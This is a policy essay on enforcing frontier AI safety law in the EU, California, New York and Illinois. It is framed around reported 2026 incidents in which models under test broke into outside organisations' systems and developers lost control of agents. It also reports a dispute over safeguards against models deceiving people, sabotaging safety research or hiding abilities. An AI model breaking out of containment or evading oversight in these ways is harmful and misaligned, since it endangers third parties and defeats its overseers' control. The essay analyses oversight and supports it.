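# Will governments enforce stronger AI safety rules? The evidence from AI law so far and from earlier technologies

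## What it takes to enforce a safety rule, and which rules bind frontier AI

AI safety rules are legal duties meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, for instance by helping someone build a biological weapon, attacking computer networks, or escaping their developers' control. The newest rules apply to frontier models, the most capable general AI models of their time, which legislators mostly define by the computing power used to train them. For years no safety law dealt specifically with these models, and their developers made promises instead. Then the European Union passed its AI Act in 2024, California and New York adopted laws in 2025, and Illinois added one in July 2026.

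A safety law can be in force for years without anyone paying a fine or changing a product. Governments can also postpone a rule, weaken it or replace it with a less strict one. Whether they would enforce their existing rules and adopt stricter ones was a fairly theoretical question until July 2026, when two leading AI companies disclosed that models they were testing had broken into other organisations' computers.

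### The incidents of summer 2026

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Hugging Face had announced the week before that an AI agent had compromised its systems. OpenAI traced the agent to an internal test of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, which it has since shut down. According to The Record, a cybersecurity news outlet, Hugging Face found that the agent had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials, but saw no sign of tampering with its public models. A week after its first disclosure, OpenAI added that its models had also got into four accounts on four other services in the same episode.

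The news prompted Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that a search of 141,006 test runs found three cases in which Claude models gained access to the systems of real organisations. The earliest dated from April. In the most serious case, the model reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic attributed the incidents mainly to badly configured tests and saw no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own.

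For enforcement, how the break-ins were discovered matters more than how they happened. Anthropic found its three cases only when it went looking, and the two victims it had reached by the end of July had not noticed anything either. Accounts differ on how OpenAI found out. The company wrote in July that its own security team had discovered the suspicious activity. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which opened a lawsuit against OpenAI in November, alleges that the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later. Both accounts may be true if OpenAI's staff saw something odd without understanding what it was. The Attorney General also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. In September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*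 that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were looking into tens of thousands of security incidents, many of them presumably minor.

Governments responded within months. The European Commission sent both companies formal requests for information, California sued OpenAI, and the White House settled for a voluntary accord.

### The steps of enforcement

Enforcement takes five things: a rule, a way to detect breaches, a body that decides whether a breach occurred, a sanction, and a correction of whatever was wrong. Suppose a city requires restaurants to keep raw meat below 5 °C. If the rule said "suitably cold" instead, a breach would be hard to prove. If the city has no inspectors, or relies on the restaurant's own temperature log, it may not find out that a fridge is too warm. If one official with a three-year backlog decides the cases, a ruling may take years. If the fine is less than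 the price of a new fridge, the restaurant may prefer to pay it. A restaurant could also pay a large fine and keep using the old fridge, which would leave diners at risk.

Frontier AI laws are weak at several of these steps, and weakest at detection. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants tougher rules, criticized California's law, SB 53, in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025). The group objected that the law contains no systematic way to check whether companies comply, so the state has to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and its own suspicions. The summer's events supported this objection, because a state that depends on tips cannot learn of a break-in that neither the developer nor the victim has noticed.

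Deciding whether a developer has broken a safety rule takes people who understand the technology, and the new oversight offices are only now hiring them. New York's AI oversight office got its first full-time employee in September 2026, a little over three months before the state's law takes effect (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*).

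The penalties vary widely in how heavily they would fall on a company. New York's law applies to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026), and the fine for a first violation is at most $1 million. That is 0.2% of yearly revenue for a company at the threshold and less for a larger one, though fines for several violations could add up. The EU can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026). For a company with $500 million in sales, the maximum would be $15 million, and it rises in proportion to sales.

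AI differs most from the restaurant example when it comes to correction, because fixes are harder to check. An inspector can look at a new fridge, but nobody has an equally simple test of whether a developer now keeps its models contained. A court that orders a fix therefore also needs someone who can judge whether it works. In its lawsuit, California is seeking a court-ordered fix as well as civil penalties.

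### From promises to permission

How much each step matters depends on the kind of rule. A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law obliges a company to keep, so a company that breaks one risks little more than its reputation. Twenty AI companies signed the best-known set of these commitments, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

A duty to disclose obliges a company to tell the public or the government something. SB 53 mostly imposes duties of this kind. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* explains that developers must publish a safety framework, revise it every year, and, before releasing each new frontier model, publish a report that includes the results of their catastrophic risk assessments. They must also report dangerous incidents to the state within a set time. A company breaches a duty to disclose by staying silent or making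 a false statement, which is fairly easy to prove once the truth is out. But a company may well comply by honestly publishing a thin plan. SB 53 goes somewhat beyond pure disclosure by also holding companies to the plans they publish.

Under a duty to reduce risk, the company has to make its product safer, and the regulator has to judge whether it did enough. The EU's AI Act includes such a duty. This kind of duty addresses the danger more directly than disclosure does, but it is much more demanding to enforce, because the regulator must be able to argue with the company's engineers about what counts as enough.

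Approval before release is stricter still, because the company may not sell or use the product until a public body has accepted evidence of its safety. The company must persuade the government, whereas under a disclosure or risk-reduction duty the government must discover a problem and prove it. Government delays therefore keep a product off the market rather than on it. Neither the EU nor any American state requires approval for frontier models. The White House came close to this idea in spring 2026, after Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI rules by a Washington research institute, recounts that the president's economic adviser Kevin Hassett spoke of a process in which models would be released only once "proven safe". The order that followed in June merely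 let companies offer the government early access to their models.

An approval process would not have fully addressed the summer's incidents, because they happened during tests of dangerous capabilities and approval would require more of those tests.

An independent audit, in which an outside body checks a company's safety work, falls between disclosure and approval. CSIS found that early versions of New York's law required outside evaluation but the signed text did not, and that California legislators added the requirement to their bill in July 2025 but removed it by the final version. Illinois kept its audit requirement, which Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, says no other American jurisdiction imposes by law.

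*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that regulation should start with mandatory transparency because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. That is a good reason to start with disclosure, but a much weaker reason to stop there. Without any checking, the public learns only what a company knows and chooses to admit, and in April 2026 Anthropic itself did not have the relevant information.

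### Acting too early, acting too late, and acting for the industry

The worry about outdated rules is one half of an older problem. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued that every major technology presents societies with a dilemma, now called the Collingridge dilemma. Early on, they could control the technology easily, but they do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, businesses, jobs and habits have grown up around it, and control has become slow and expensive. Collingridge advised societies to prefer decisions they can still reverse cheaply if they prove wrong, since he did not think better forecasting would solve the dilemma.

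*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, describes a closely related problem that it calls an evidence dilemma. If governments respond to AI too soon, they may lock in rules that do not work, and if they wait, they leave people exposed to serious risks. The report presents SB 53 as a way to soften this dilemma. The law trusts companies to manage their risks, requires them to hand over evidence, and lets public bodies verify it, so that later rules can be based on that evidence. This approach fits Collingridge's advice rather well, but it works only if the evidence arrives and control does not become much harder in the meantime. Neither is certain when the technology is changing so quickly.

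A government that gets the timing right can also fail through regulatory capture, in which a regulator drifts towards serving the industry it oversees. The economist George Stigler gave the classic account in 1971, arguing that industries commonly obtain regulation and shape it to their own benefit. Capture can happen without bribery because regulators depend on companies for information, hire from them, may hope to work for them, and hear from them regularly, while members of the public each have a small stake and seldom get in touch.

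AI has some of the conditions for regulatory capture, most clearly a very small pool of experts. Among the contributors and advisers to the Carnegie report, one person has since gone to Anthropic, another to OpenAI, and a third to the California office that receives incident reports. Such moves mean that the people who write the rules, apply them and have to follow them will often be former colleagues. They are not evidence of capture, and a regulator could not do its job without such experts. Funding could also give companies influence, because New York will charge large developers for the cost of overseeing them, which gives its oversight office a steady income from the companies it regulates. However, the charge is compulsory, so companies cannot withhold it when they dislike a decision.

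### The rules in December 2026

Most of these laws are so new that their enforcers have barely started. The European Commission's AI Office has had its powers over frontier models since 2 August 2026. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes the deadlines and penalties in California's law, and EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) describes those in New York's RAISE Act. The Illinois law covers models with more than $500 million in yearly revenue whose training took massive computing power (Dougherty, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026).

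| Place | Main duties | Enforcer | Maximum penalty | Action so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Assess and reduce serious risks; meet transparency rules | AI Office of the European Commission | 3% of yearly sales | Requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic, October 2026 |
| California | Publish a safety framework and keep to it; report serious incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Attorney General | $1 million per violation | Lawsuit against OpenAI, November 2026, under older state laws |
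| New York (from 1 January 2027) | Register with the state; report serious incidents within 72 hours | Attorney General, with an office in the state's financial regulator | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | Registration portal and enforcement unit set up, November 2026 |
| Illinois (from 2027) | Undergo independent audits; report on large-scale risks | State authorities, relying on outside auditors | None can apply before 2027 | None yet |
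| US federal government | No binding safety rule for frontier models | None | None | Voluntary testing agreements with five companies |

The table has no row for China because Chinese rules apply to AI services offered to the public and do not single out frontier models. The rules do include a state check before release.

The EU has the broadest rules in the table. CSIS concluded that they cover more models, more kinds of risk and more kinds of harm than any American state's. The state laws reserve the word "catastrophic" for events on the scale of 50 to 100 deaths or a billion dollars in damage, and nothing that became public in July came close to that. California's Attorney General brought the state's case under unfair competition and public nuisance statutes, which are much older than SB 53 and contain no provisions on AI. The case is the most forceful step any government in the table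 has taken against a frontier developer, but it does not rest on a frontier AI law, and no developer has yet paid a fine under one.

Congress could also override the three state laws with federal law (preemption). The Trump administration has pressed for this, but the Senate voted 99–1 in July 2025 to remove one such attempt from a budget bill.

### Nine cases and the questions to ask of them

A few months of enforcement cannot show how these laws will fare over ten years. The history of older technologies can show more. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which California's governor commissioned after vetoing a stricter bill, also drew on historical analysis.

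Four of the nine cases are the present-day governments that make the rules for most of the companies building frontier models: the European Union, the American states, the US federal government and China. The other five are older, and each tests one part of enforcement. A law about medicine labels gave way to a requirement to prove safety before sale. Scientists' own worries about recombinant DNA, the joining of genes from different organisms, led to conditions on research money. A single agency both promoted and regulated American nuclear power until Congress split it. Before the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the aviation regulator had left much of its checking to the manufacturer, a practice known as delegation. European data protection combines very large fines with very slow cases, often against big technology companies.

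These five cases are famous mostly because something went wrong or nearly did, and rules that worked without incident are less well documented. Counting successes and failures among the five would therefore be a poor guide to how often enforcement succeeds in general. They are better evidence of how enforcement breaks down and what repaired it. For each of the nine cases, it is useful to know what prompted the rule, what the regulator could see, what it had the power to stop, what it did, and what followed.

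## The European Union's AI Act and its first inquiries

The European Commission, the EU's executive, can demand documents from the companies that build frontier models, inspect the models, order changes to them, take them off the European market and fine their developers. It uses these powers through a department called the AI Office. By early December 2026 it had done no more than ask questions. The powers are only four months old, so the lack of a fine is not yet a sign of weakness. But enforcement already faces an obstacle, because the Act exempts much of the research that companies do before they release a model, and the summer's break-ins happened during tests.

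### What the Act requires of developers

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and be built into other companies' products. Article 53 applies to every company that provides such a model. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), a provider's main duties are to document certain information for the authorities and for companies that build on its model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a sufficiently detailed summary of its training material.

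Article 55 adds duties for models "with systemic risk", meaning those that could cause harm on a large scale. This category is the Act's nearest equivalent to frontier models. The Act presumes that a model belongs in it if training took more than 10^25 computing operations, and the European Commission can add others. Providers of these models must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Commission says the risks include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

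Some of these duties begin before a model goes on sale. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* explains that a provider must notify the Commission when it knows it is developing one of the most advanced models. The Commission has also stated that such models must go through an evaluation before they enter the EU market. The provider does this evaluation itself and does not need the Commission's permission to start selling.

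Article 55 is so general that a company could reasonably wonder how much testing is enough. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is meant to answer this. It came out in July 2025 as guidance on how to comply with the Act, according to Security Management's *EU Commission Releases Security Requirements for Advanced General-Purpose AI Providers*. Signing is voluntary, and the Commission says most of the relevant companies have signed. A company that doesn't sign must still meet the Act's requirements and show the AI Office how it does so by other means.

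Whoever writes such a code can also narrow the law without amending it. Politicians who had negotiated the Act raised this worry in the *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025) to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology. They objected that the draft Code made it voluntary for companies to assess and reduce various risks to fundamental rights and democracy, and they said they had never intended this. The Commission's August 2026 list of risks, which includes threats to fundamental rights, is closer to the negotiators' reading than that draft was.

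### A year without powers

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. During that year, the AI Office was to work closely with providers to help them comply, as EUbusiness reported when the Commission published its guidelines.

Compliance that year was uneven. Many developers published only a cursory summary of their training data or none at all, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Giving the EU access to models was also voluntary. The Decoder reported that when the EU wanted access in the spring to new models with strong hacking abilities, OpenAI was already in talks with the Commission, but Anthropic's cooperation was harder to get. Anthropic did offer the EU's cybersecurity agency access to its Mythos model. Virkkunen told the European Parliament that from August,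 developers would have to comply with requests for information and, where necessary, access.

The Commission now has four main powers.

| Article | What the Commission can do | Known use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and other information | Requests to more than 30 companies in August, further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic in the autumn |
| 92 | Evaluate a model, itself or through independent experts, and demand access for this purpose | None |
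| 93 | Require a company to comply or reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None |
| 101 | Fine a provider | None |

The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). The €15 million figure matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the powers cover any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters, and a company can be fined just for refusing to answer a request for information.

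The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure. The Commission adopted it on 20 July, the day before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Its rules on access to models are surprisingly strong. The Commission can ask for a model's source code, its weights (the numbers produced by training that make the model work), and every level of access that the company gives its own employees. It can also make the company switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do, which is useful because a company that could watch the tests might tune its model to pass them. When the Commission hires outside experts, it must consider any contracts they have had with the provider over at least the previous 12 months.

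Before the Commission can impose a fine, it must open formal proceedings, send the company its preliminary findings, and give the company at least 21 days to reply and a chance to see the evidence. It may investigate before opening proceedings. At that stage it may also order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if the evidence points at first sight to a breach and there is an urgent risk of serious damage.

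The regulation sets no deadline for the Commission to finish a case, except that it must impose any fine within five years of the conduct. Each formal step, including a request for information, restarts the five-year period, up to a total of ten years, not counting time spent before the EU's Court of Justice. A case about conduct in the summer of 2026 could therefore lawfully run until 2036, when the models involved would be long obsolete.

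### From questions to proceedings

At the end of July, Commission officials told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed them privately of the break-ins before going public, according to a report carried by Euronext. But Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post, as Gao (2026) reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. In both accounts, the information came from the companies, and the AI Office had not detected the break-ins itself.

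The first formal requests for information went out on 24 August, three weeks after the powers took effect, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in Europe. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received one. Most of the requests seem to have been about fairly basic duties. Euractiv found that the Commission had asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules, and had picked developers who had not published their training summary or had ignored its informal questions.

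Some developers of the most advanced models also received questions about safety. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had asked how they stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outside, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Virkkunen did not name the companies, but she said some providers had received no such request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them.

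The date of the requests about the summer's incidents is less certain. On 9 October, the news agency dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic after the attacks. A Swiss agency report in Inside IT, *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026), followed three days later. Also on 9 October, Virkkunen spoke to the Scientific Panel, outside experts who advise the AI Office, at a special meeting the Commission had convened on incidents in which developers lost control of their models. But according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), the requests she described there were the "first" ones, sent to leading developers around the world. They covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring, which closely match what she had told Euractiv in August. Some of the October coverage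 may therefore have been about the August letters.

By late November, a Commission spokesperson had described questions to OpenAI and Anthropic that clearly concerned the incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. Stanciuc dates the requests about the break-ins to October, so the November report may describe the same letters or a further round.

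Several outlets called all this an investigation, including Euronews in *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) on 14 October. That is fair in everyday language, but the Commission had not opened legal proceedings against either company. Euronews also reported that the AI Office had sent its requests because the documents the two companies had volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing to open proceedings, perhaps that month or in January. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies, as Stanciuc relates. At that point the Commission had not made any preliminary findings or found a breach. Opening proceedings would be a real escalation, but a fine would still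 be several steps away.

### Does the Act cover a test that goes wrong?

The companies' best defence may be that the Act does not apply to the break-ins. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development on a model before the company puts it on the market. Lawyers quoted in October argued that this exemption puts the break-ins outside the AI Office's authority, since both companies' models were being tested at the time. The exemption does not cover "testing in real-world conditions", but the break-ins probably do not count as such testing, because the Act uses the phrase for planned trials outside the laboratory and neither company had planned for its models to reach anyone's real systems.

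People familiar with the Commission's thinking gave Bloomberg a different view, saying that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the exemption. On this reading, the breach would be the company's poor judgment and containment of the danger, and the break-in would be the evidence for it.

The structure of the Act gives this argument some support. A provider has to notify the Commission while it is still developing an advanced model, and has to evaluate the model before selling it. It would be odd if the law required a company to test for dangerous abilities before release but had no bearing on whether it tested safely. A defence lawyer could answer that these duties are conditions for selling a model in Europe, so they apply only to models a company brings to market. The Commission's argument is weakest for the more capable of the models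 involved, a research prototype, because OpenAI shut it down. The argument is stronger for GPT-5.6 Sol, which *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) calls OpenAI's flagship. If Sol was already on sale in Europe during the test, an exemption for work before release would be hard to apply to it.

The Commission could also have trouble fining the companies for the incidents they disclosed in July, because all of them took place before 2 August 2026, when it gained its power to fine. The duties already applied, but a company could argue that it should not be fined for conduct from a time when no one could impose a fine. The Commission could avoid this problem by focusing on how the companies have managed the risks since, which it has asked them about.

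If the exemption covers everything that happens before a release, the Commission cannot act against a developer whose prototype breaks into a hospital's computers, as long as the developer never sells it. If the exemption is very narrow, companies may run fewer tests of dangerous abilities or disclose less about what goes wrong in them. The narrower reading seems better for safety, because companies already have strong reasons to test, and outsiders harmed by an escaped prototype never agreed to the risk. The EU's courts will have to decide whether it is also the correct reading of the law, which may take years.

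### Forty people and a panel

The AI Office has more than 140 employees, and over 40 of them, mostly people with technical backgrounds, work in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Stan put the team at 36 in late July. Either way, it is far smaller than the companies under supervision but much larger than New York's new office, which has one full-time employee.

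Pour Demain, a think tank that favours strong enforcement, found these resources inadequate for the work ahead. It recommended having at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. That would be about four times as many people as the safety unit has now.

The AI Office can draw on outside help in the meantime. Its Scientific Panel has 60 independent experts, most of them academics. A simple majority of them can alert the AI Office to a dangerous model, and the Commission can then demand information, evaluate the model and request measures, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains. The Office has also appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as its lead scientific adviser. A separate EU centre for evaluating models, whose focus includes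 cybersecurity, should start work in 2027.

None of this shows the AI Office what happens inside a company that discloses little, so the office has opened channels for tips. Employees of AI companies can report possible breaches through a secure whistleblower tool. Companies that build products on another company's model can complain to the Commission if they think the model's provider has broken Articles 53 to 55, a right described in the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). These customers may well notice missing documentation, but they are much less likely to hear about an accident in a test laboratory, which an employee would be better placed to report.

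National authorities enforce the Act for most other AI systems, and many governments have been slow to set these authorities up. Gao, citing the European Parliament's research service, reported that only 8 of the 27 member states had told the Commission their single point of contact by March 2026, though the deadline was August 2025. On 30 July 2026, three days before enforcement began, Ireland's Department of Enterprise (2026) was still announcing appointments to the country's new AI office. The delay hardly affects frontier models, because the Commission supervises their providers directly, but it may leave a person treated unfairly by an AI hiring tool with nobody to complain to.

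### Delay, and the case for lighter rules

The EU has already postponed part of the Act. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters*, reported that Virkkunen opposed a delay in September 2025, while the Commission was considering one. Two months later the Commission proposed the AI Omnibus, a law that amends the Act. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. High-risk systems inside products covered by other EU safety laws have until 2 August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The Omnibus also tightened the Act by banning, from December 2026, AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

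Supporters of the delay pointed out that the technical standards companies were supposed to follow were unfinished, and that the bodies that would check their products were not ready. Many European businesses wanted a broader delay. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 companies, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause that would also cover general-purpose models. They feared that unclear and overlapping rules would hold European firms back while American and Chinese competitors moved ahead.

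The argument about missing standards is a good one for high-risk systems, where thousands of companies, many of them small, would have had to guess what the law required. It is much weaker for frontier models. Only a handful of large companies make them, and most have signed the Code of Practice, which sets out what the AI Office expects. The EU in effect accepted this distinction, since the Omnibus left the Commission's powers over general-purpose models unchanged. In July 2026, *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity* presented the Act as the strongest framework in the world against the risks of advanced AI.

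The competition argument is harder to dismiss, because rules do cost money and Europe has few frontier developers. But the heaviest duties fall on the developers of the most advanced models, who are mostly American, and any developer that sells in Europe has to meet them. In a November open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, a group of civil society organisations, researchers and members of the European Parliament argued that full enforcement would benefit European companies. They also wanted the Commission to follow up its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market.

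One can also argue for a light touch in how the AI Office works, whatever the rules require. The Office says its first choice is "technical compliance dialogues", which are private talks with developers' staff, and it plans to use its formal powers where these talks are not enough. This makes sense for a unit of about 40 people. Engineers will probably explain more in a working meeting than in a letter that their lawyers have checked. Virkkunen's remark about close dialogue suggests that the talks have gone well with some companies.

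The weakness of this approach is that the AI Office may accept companies' claims without checking them. The November letter pointed out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify them, for example by checking how much computing power a company used or whether its evaluation results are accurate. Dialogue has already failed with the developers who ignored informal questions about copyright, and apparently also with the two whose voluntary documents the AI Office found insufficient. The power to evaluate models under Article 92 is meant for this situation. It lets the AI Office test a developer's claims about a model directly, and the Office could order an evaluation now without first opening proceedings.

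## State laws in California, New York and Illinois, and the lawsuit against OpenAI

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in and similar incidents, while the European Commission was still asking questions. SB 53, the state's law for frontier models, had been in force since January, but the summer's break-ins did not meet its threshold for an incident report.

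### How SB 53 works

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", which the Future of Privacy Forum describes as companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using very large amounts of computing power. The threshold is 10^26 computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. Only developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue have the heaviest duties. Smaller frontier developers must still report serious incidents and must not mislead the public about catastrophic risks.

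A large developer has to publish a safety framework that sets out how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks and how it protects its models from theft or tampering (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). The catastrophic risks include AI help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, serious cyberattacks that a model carries out by itself, and models that evade human control.

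The law leaves the content of the framework largely to the developer. The developer must explain how it decides that a model has become dangerous, but the state sets no threshold of its own. The developer must follow its framework but may change it at any time if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It also must not make misleading statements about whether it is complying, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

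Developers must report incidents to the California Office of Emergency Services within 15 days or 24 hours. Large developers also send the office regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. SB 53 therefore covers some of what happens before a release, but the state learns of it mainly through the developer's own summaries.

Whistleblowers are the main check on those summaries. The law protects employees who tell a regulator or their employer about a danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). It covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. An engineer on another team who finds a problem would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

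Only the Attorney General can sue over a violation, and the penalty depends on how serious the violation is, up to a maximum of $1 million.

### What California dropped from SB 1047

California's legislature had passed a much stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. State senator Scott Wiener wrote both that bill and SB 53. Eight members of Congress from California took the unusual step of intervening against SB 1047 (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it singled out models by their size and cost, whether or not they were used in risky settings, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. He then convened the expert group whose report became the basis for SB 53.

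| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a dangerous model | Banned if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Allowed if the company follows its own framework and publishes its risk assessment |
| Shutdown | Developers had to be able to shut a model down fully | No such duty |
| Outside audit | Every year | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, including when a model acted on its own in a way that raised the risk of critical harm | Within 15 days, in most cases only if someone is hurt |
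| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation |

The first loss in the table is the most important. SB 1047 would have let the state argue in court that a model was too dangerous to release, even if the company's own plan allowed the release. Under SB 53, the state can generally argue only that the company broke its plan, misled people or failed to file something. The maximum fine is also much lower. For a first violation involving a model trained with $1 billion worth of computing power, it would have been $100 million under SB 1047, a hundred times the maximum under SB 53.

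An analysis prepared for the California Legislature described SB 53 as "much narrower than its predecessor" and its approach as "very light-touch". Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that lawmakers weakened the law after lobbying by the technology industry. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, two industry associations, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed the bill in the summer of 2025, while the California Chamber of Commerce wanted amendments. But the committee strengthened the bill at that stage, for instance by requiring developers to state capability thresholds.

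SB 53 is narrower than SB 1047, which never became law. An earlier version of SB 53 passed the state Senate 37–0. Now that SB 53 is law, legislators can amend it, and the incidents of 2026 gave them a specific reason to do so.

### How New York and Illinois differ

New York's RAISE Act followed a similar path. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before signing it that removed the ban and cut the maximum fines to a tenth of those amounts.

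The three state laws use the same revenue threshold for large developers, so they mostly bind the same few companies. Under all three, a start-up with several billion dollars from investors but few customers could train a very powerful model without having to meet the strictest duties.

The laws differ mostly in how a state finds out what is going on. New York's 72-hour deadline for incident reports is much shorter than California's usual one. That helps the state respond to an emergency, but not to an incident that the developer doesn't have to report or hasn't noticed.

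Illinois chose audits. An auditor with access to a company's records can check whether the company did what it promised in its framework, without waiting for something to go wrong. But few outside firms can evaluate a frontier model, and if developers choose and pay their own auditors, as companies do for financial audits, the auditors will have some reason to be lenient.

Neither law applies until 2027, so California's is the only one of the three with a record to examine.

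### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

SB 53 had been in effect for about five weeks when an outside group accused OpenAI of breaking it. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in the company's Preparedness Framework. At that level, the framework calls for special safeguards meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

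OpenAI replied that it had complied. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", but said the extra safeguards were needed only when a model combined high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for long periods). The company had explained this reading in the safety report it published with the model. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked such autonomy, based on indirect tests and its own experts' judgment.

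The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not really know that the model lacked long-range autonomy, because OpenAI admitted having no definitive test for it and one of the company's earlier, weaker models already led international benchmarks for completing tasks without help. It also argued that if the framework was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that had sponsored SB 53, wrote that the text did not look ambiguous to him.

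The second answer is stronger, because a company is not really bound by a promise if it can decide what the promise meant once it becomes inconvenient. OpenAI could have amended the framework openly, which SB 53 allows. But OpenAI published its interpretation, so it would be difficult to show that it tried to hide anything, and the exception for reasonable statements made in good faith might well have protected it.

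The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no public action had followed by early December 2026. The state may have investigated and found no breach, or it may never have investigated. Outsiders can't tell, so other developers learned nothing about how California interprets an ambiguous framework.

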